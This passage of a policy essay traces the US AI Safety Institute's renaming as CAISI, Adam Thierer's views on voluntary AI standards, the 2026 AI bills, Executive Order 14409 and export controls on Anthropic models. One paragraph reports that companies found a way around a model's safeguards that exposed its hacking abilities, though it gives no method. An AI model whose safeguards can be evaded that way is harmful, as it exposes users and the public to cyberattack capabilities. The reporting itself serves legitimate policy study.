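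The shortage of time helps explain why the bill never had a separate floor debate, especially after the committee lost its May date. It doesn't explain why negotiators left the bill out of the defense package, since they included measures as remote from defense as regional technology hubs. Differences between the House and Senate texts probably mattered less than Cruz's opposition or the election. H.R. 9497 was much narrower than S. 4178, but Obernolte thought at least part of it could pass, and neither Schumer nor Young blamed a disputed clause.

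Young said in December that nobody had ever "offered a substantive objection" to the policy, which is hard to accept given that Cruz had tried to remove the institute from the bill. But Young also offered to rename the bill and edit it to meet critics' concerns. He reintroduced it in February 2026 as the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*.

There is no public evidence that Thierer's writing affected the outcome. Cruz did not cite him in his July statement, and Axios' December account mentions Cruz but not Thierer. The Republican complaint about AISI's broad remit resembles Thierer's warning about discretion, but Republicans could have drawn it from the bill's text or from their party's hostility to Biden's order. Senate staff may have read his work, and private influence is difficult to rule out, but they would have found mixed advice in it, because in April he had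 judged S. 4178 acceptable on balance.

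## From AISI to CAISI: what happened to the institute and to the warning

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but AISI remained in place. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He didn't need Congress's consent because Congress had never written AISI into law.

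### The new mission

In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under "the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." AISI's standards were voluntary and had never legally limited anyone, so he was implying that they had the kind of practical force Thierer had warned about.

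Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the name. His list of duties also left out the authentication of AI-generated content and the "societal harm" that AISI's director had wanted to examine. CAISI kept most of AISI's working method. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, test their models, help write guidelines and act as industry's main contact in government. A week later, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the center would remain part of the agency.

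CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The testbeds in S. 4178 had similar priorities, so the change was smaller than it sounded. The new duties mostly concerned other countries. CAISI would evaluate foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in adversaries' models and follow the state of international competition. It would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, whereas Cruz had feared in 2024 that the institute would import such regulation.

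### CAISI's work since the renaming

In May 2026 many other leading developers joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting CAISI test models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The month before, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and some administration officials now wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug." Some free-market writers had come to see CAISI as a defense against regulation. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against the officials in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), describing CAISI's voluntary testing as an "early alert system" that made licensing unnecessary.

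CAISI's own position soon weakened. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, without a public explanation, as Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. In November CAISI had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), says CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It also gives CAISI a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and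 Standards for Super Intelligence.

Supporters of S. 4178 had predicted this kind of instability. A statute could have set the center's place in government, its duties and its obligation to publish, though it could not have kept Fall in his job or stopped every informal request from the White House. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also lists the lack of a statutory basis among the center's weaknesses. The halt to publication matters for Thierer's argument too, because outsiders are now less likely to learn what CAISI tells developers and whether developers feel free to ignore it.

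### Thierer's position in 2025

Thierer sounded more welcoming toward the institute in June 2025 than he had the year before. The Senate was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, and he told the news service MLex that he would like Congress to follow it with a federal framework, "perhaps codifying" CAISI. The quoted words are the reporter's paraphrase in the R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*.

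He was more definite in September, when he testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, said that NIST and CAISI "should oversee frontier model safety and security issues" and that Congress could give them "additional authority" and more money. He also wanted Congress to have the two bodies run a standing working group on conflicts between federal and state AI policy, which could, for example, agree on common definitions for state child-safety rules. In 2024 he had asked lawmakers to keep the Commerce Department's discretion narrow and its standards voluntary. He did not say what the additional authority should be, but the phrase suggests more than the Senate had offered AISI.

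In his testimony, he does not mention the earlier warning, but he does explain why he wanted a federal overseer. He asked Congress to override state regulation of frontier models because one large state's rules could affect developers everywhere and state officials lacked technical expertise and classified intelligence. Congress would find it easier to displace the states if a federal body was already responsible for the subject, and CAISI was the obvious candidate. The best-supported explanation for the change is therefore that he wanted to override state laws.

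CAISI's narrower mission may have made it more acceptable to Thierer. He had complained that safety has no fixed measure, and testing whether a model can help with chemical weapons leaves less room for political judgment than testing for societal harm. But he did not give this as a reason, and the "frontier model safety" he assigned to CAISI is broader than Lutnick's list. The new administration may also have reassured him, since he quoted Trump approvingly on the need for a single federal standard. Partisanship alone is a poor explanation, though, because he sharply criticized the same administration in 2026.

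The change was also smaller than it looks. Thierer had favored S. 4178 on balance in April 2024, and he had supported the Thune-Klobuchar bill even though it contained penalties. He was consistently more comfortable with powers Congress defined than with powers officials developed for themselves.

### The 2026 bills

Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill as S. 3952 on February 26, 2026, with CAISI in place of AISI. It would authorize the center to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. The bill keeps the 2024 version's consortium, testbeds, prize competitions and extended hiring authority, along with rules on outside fellows. Cruz now chairs the Commerce Committee, and the bill was still a proposal in early December.

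Obernolte made more progress in the House. On June 25 the Science Committee unanimously approved his bill to codify CAISI, which would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, compared with an appropriation of up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it so that negotiators could settle the amount later. The bill had apparently not reached the House floor by early December.

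He had already published a far more ambitious draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would override many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 4, 2026). In exchange, it would move CAISI out of NIST, fund it at $100 million a year and give it what *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls a "quasi-regulatory role."

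Under the draft, large developers would have to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. They would also have to hire independent auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. CAISI would license the auditors and write the rules for their work. It could penalize a developer that refused to hire an auditor or withheld records, but Bullock found no clear power to make a developer fix the weaknesses an auditor identified.

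This draft partly supports Thierer's prediction, since just over two years after S. 4178 was introduced, legislators proposed building binding rules around the same office. But Obernolte and Trahan proposed to do so openly, through an Act of Congress that would expire after three years unless renewed. They also combined two things Thierer had asked for in 2025, an override of state laws and more authority for CAISI. The compulsory audits fit his views less well. The Cato Institute welcomed a stronger CAISI but worried that licensing the auditors could lead to regulatory capture. The bill was still a discussion draft in July, and Congress had not enacted it by early December.

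In September, Cruz was preparing a safety bill with Klobuchar and Thune, now the majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." Two years earlier, he had fought a voluntary testing program that covered both subjects. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. If Cruz's bill had these terms, he was considering much stricter rules than anything in S. 4178.

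The talks had stalled by September 29, when Everett and Gold reported that there would be no committee action before the November elections (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. In October, Cantwell published her own principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). After the elections, Londono expected new members to seek heavier regulation but noted that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse, as S. 4178 did.

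### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, without waiting for Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security Departments to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

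The order does not mention CAISI. The three departments had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the NSA decides which models to cover. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that by August the NSA's deputy director was seeking access to "all" models.

Under the order's terms, companies can refuse the review. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, and it cites no statute that would let the president impose them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would immediately block a compulsory scheme without such a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

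The administration completed the detailed framework in August but kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered by the framework among the unknowns. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't check whether its terms are as voluntary as the order said they would be.

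### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its letter required a license before any foreign national could receive them, even inside the United States, according to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*. The Cato Institute explains that Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because this requirement was so complex to apply.

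The administration had a security reason. Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that exposed the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that the decision followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. CAISI may have advised the department internally, but the order rested on export law, not on CAISI's guidelines or testing agreements.

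Anthropic could decline a suggestion from CAISI, but not the department's controls. The department published no rule for the case and disclosed neither its standard of evidence nor a way to appeal. It later lifted the controls, and Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of tested cases. The legal basis for the controls remains doubtful. An analysis in the Harvard Law Review calls the export regulations a strained fit, partly because the department had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

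OpenAI's experience two weeks later was closer to the jawboning that Thierer had predicted. On June 26 it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Officials approved a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request. It may have shared the government's security concerns, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), both concluded that the government now had a licensing system in all but name.

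Thierer agreed. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he called the government's vetting "not voluntary at all" and objected that "politically unfavored actors" might have to withdraw their models. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) records that Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also predicted that arbitrary export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models." In these comments, Thierer was criticizing the administration's use of power, not CAISI. In September, he attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

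Thierer's 2024 warning covered the whole Commerce Department. In June 2026 the department did briefly control who could use a leading model, but it used a power that did not depend on AISI. Even so, Lutnick told CAISI in his 2025 statement to work with the bureau that administers export controls, so a developer that shares a model for voluntary testing might worry that the results will be used against it. The 2024 House bill, H.R. 9497, would have forbidden using them that way.

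### How a NIST standard hardened before

Cybersecurity offers better evidence for Thierer's mechanism. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, traces the history of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which the agency published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. Congress wrote NIST's role into law the same year but kept the framework voluntary. In 2016, officials reorganized the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework's categories. A year later, Trump ordered agencies to use the framework, and the White House budget office could cut the technology budgets of those that fell short.

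The framework then spread through government contracts. Ohio, Utah and other states also gave companies that followed such standards a defense against lawsuits over data breaches. A company could still ignore the framework without breaking the law, but it might lose federal business or the legal defense. This is close to the path Thierer described, although officials and legislators outside NIST attached the consequences. The framework generally remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure.

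The same could happen with CAISI's guidance, because the government is also a large buyer of AI. Liccardo, a Democratic representative from California, proposed a more direct version in May 2026. Under his bill, CAISI would define the best safety practices for particular risks and identify the models that met them. The developers of those models would gain relief from liability. A developer could still refuse to follow CAISI's practices, but it would face lawsuits that its competitors could avoid.
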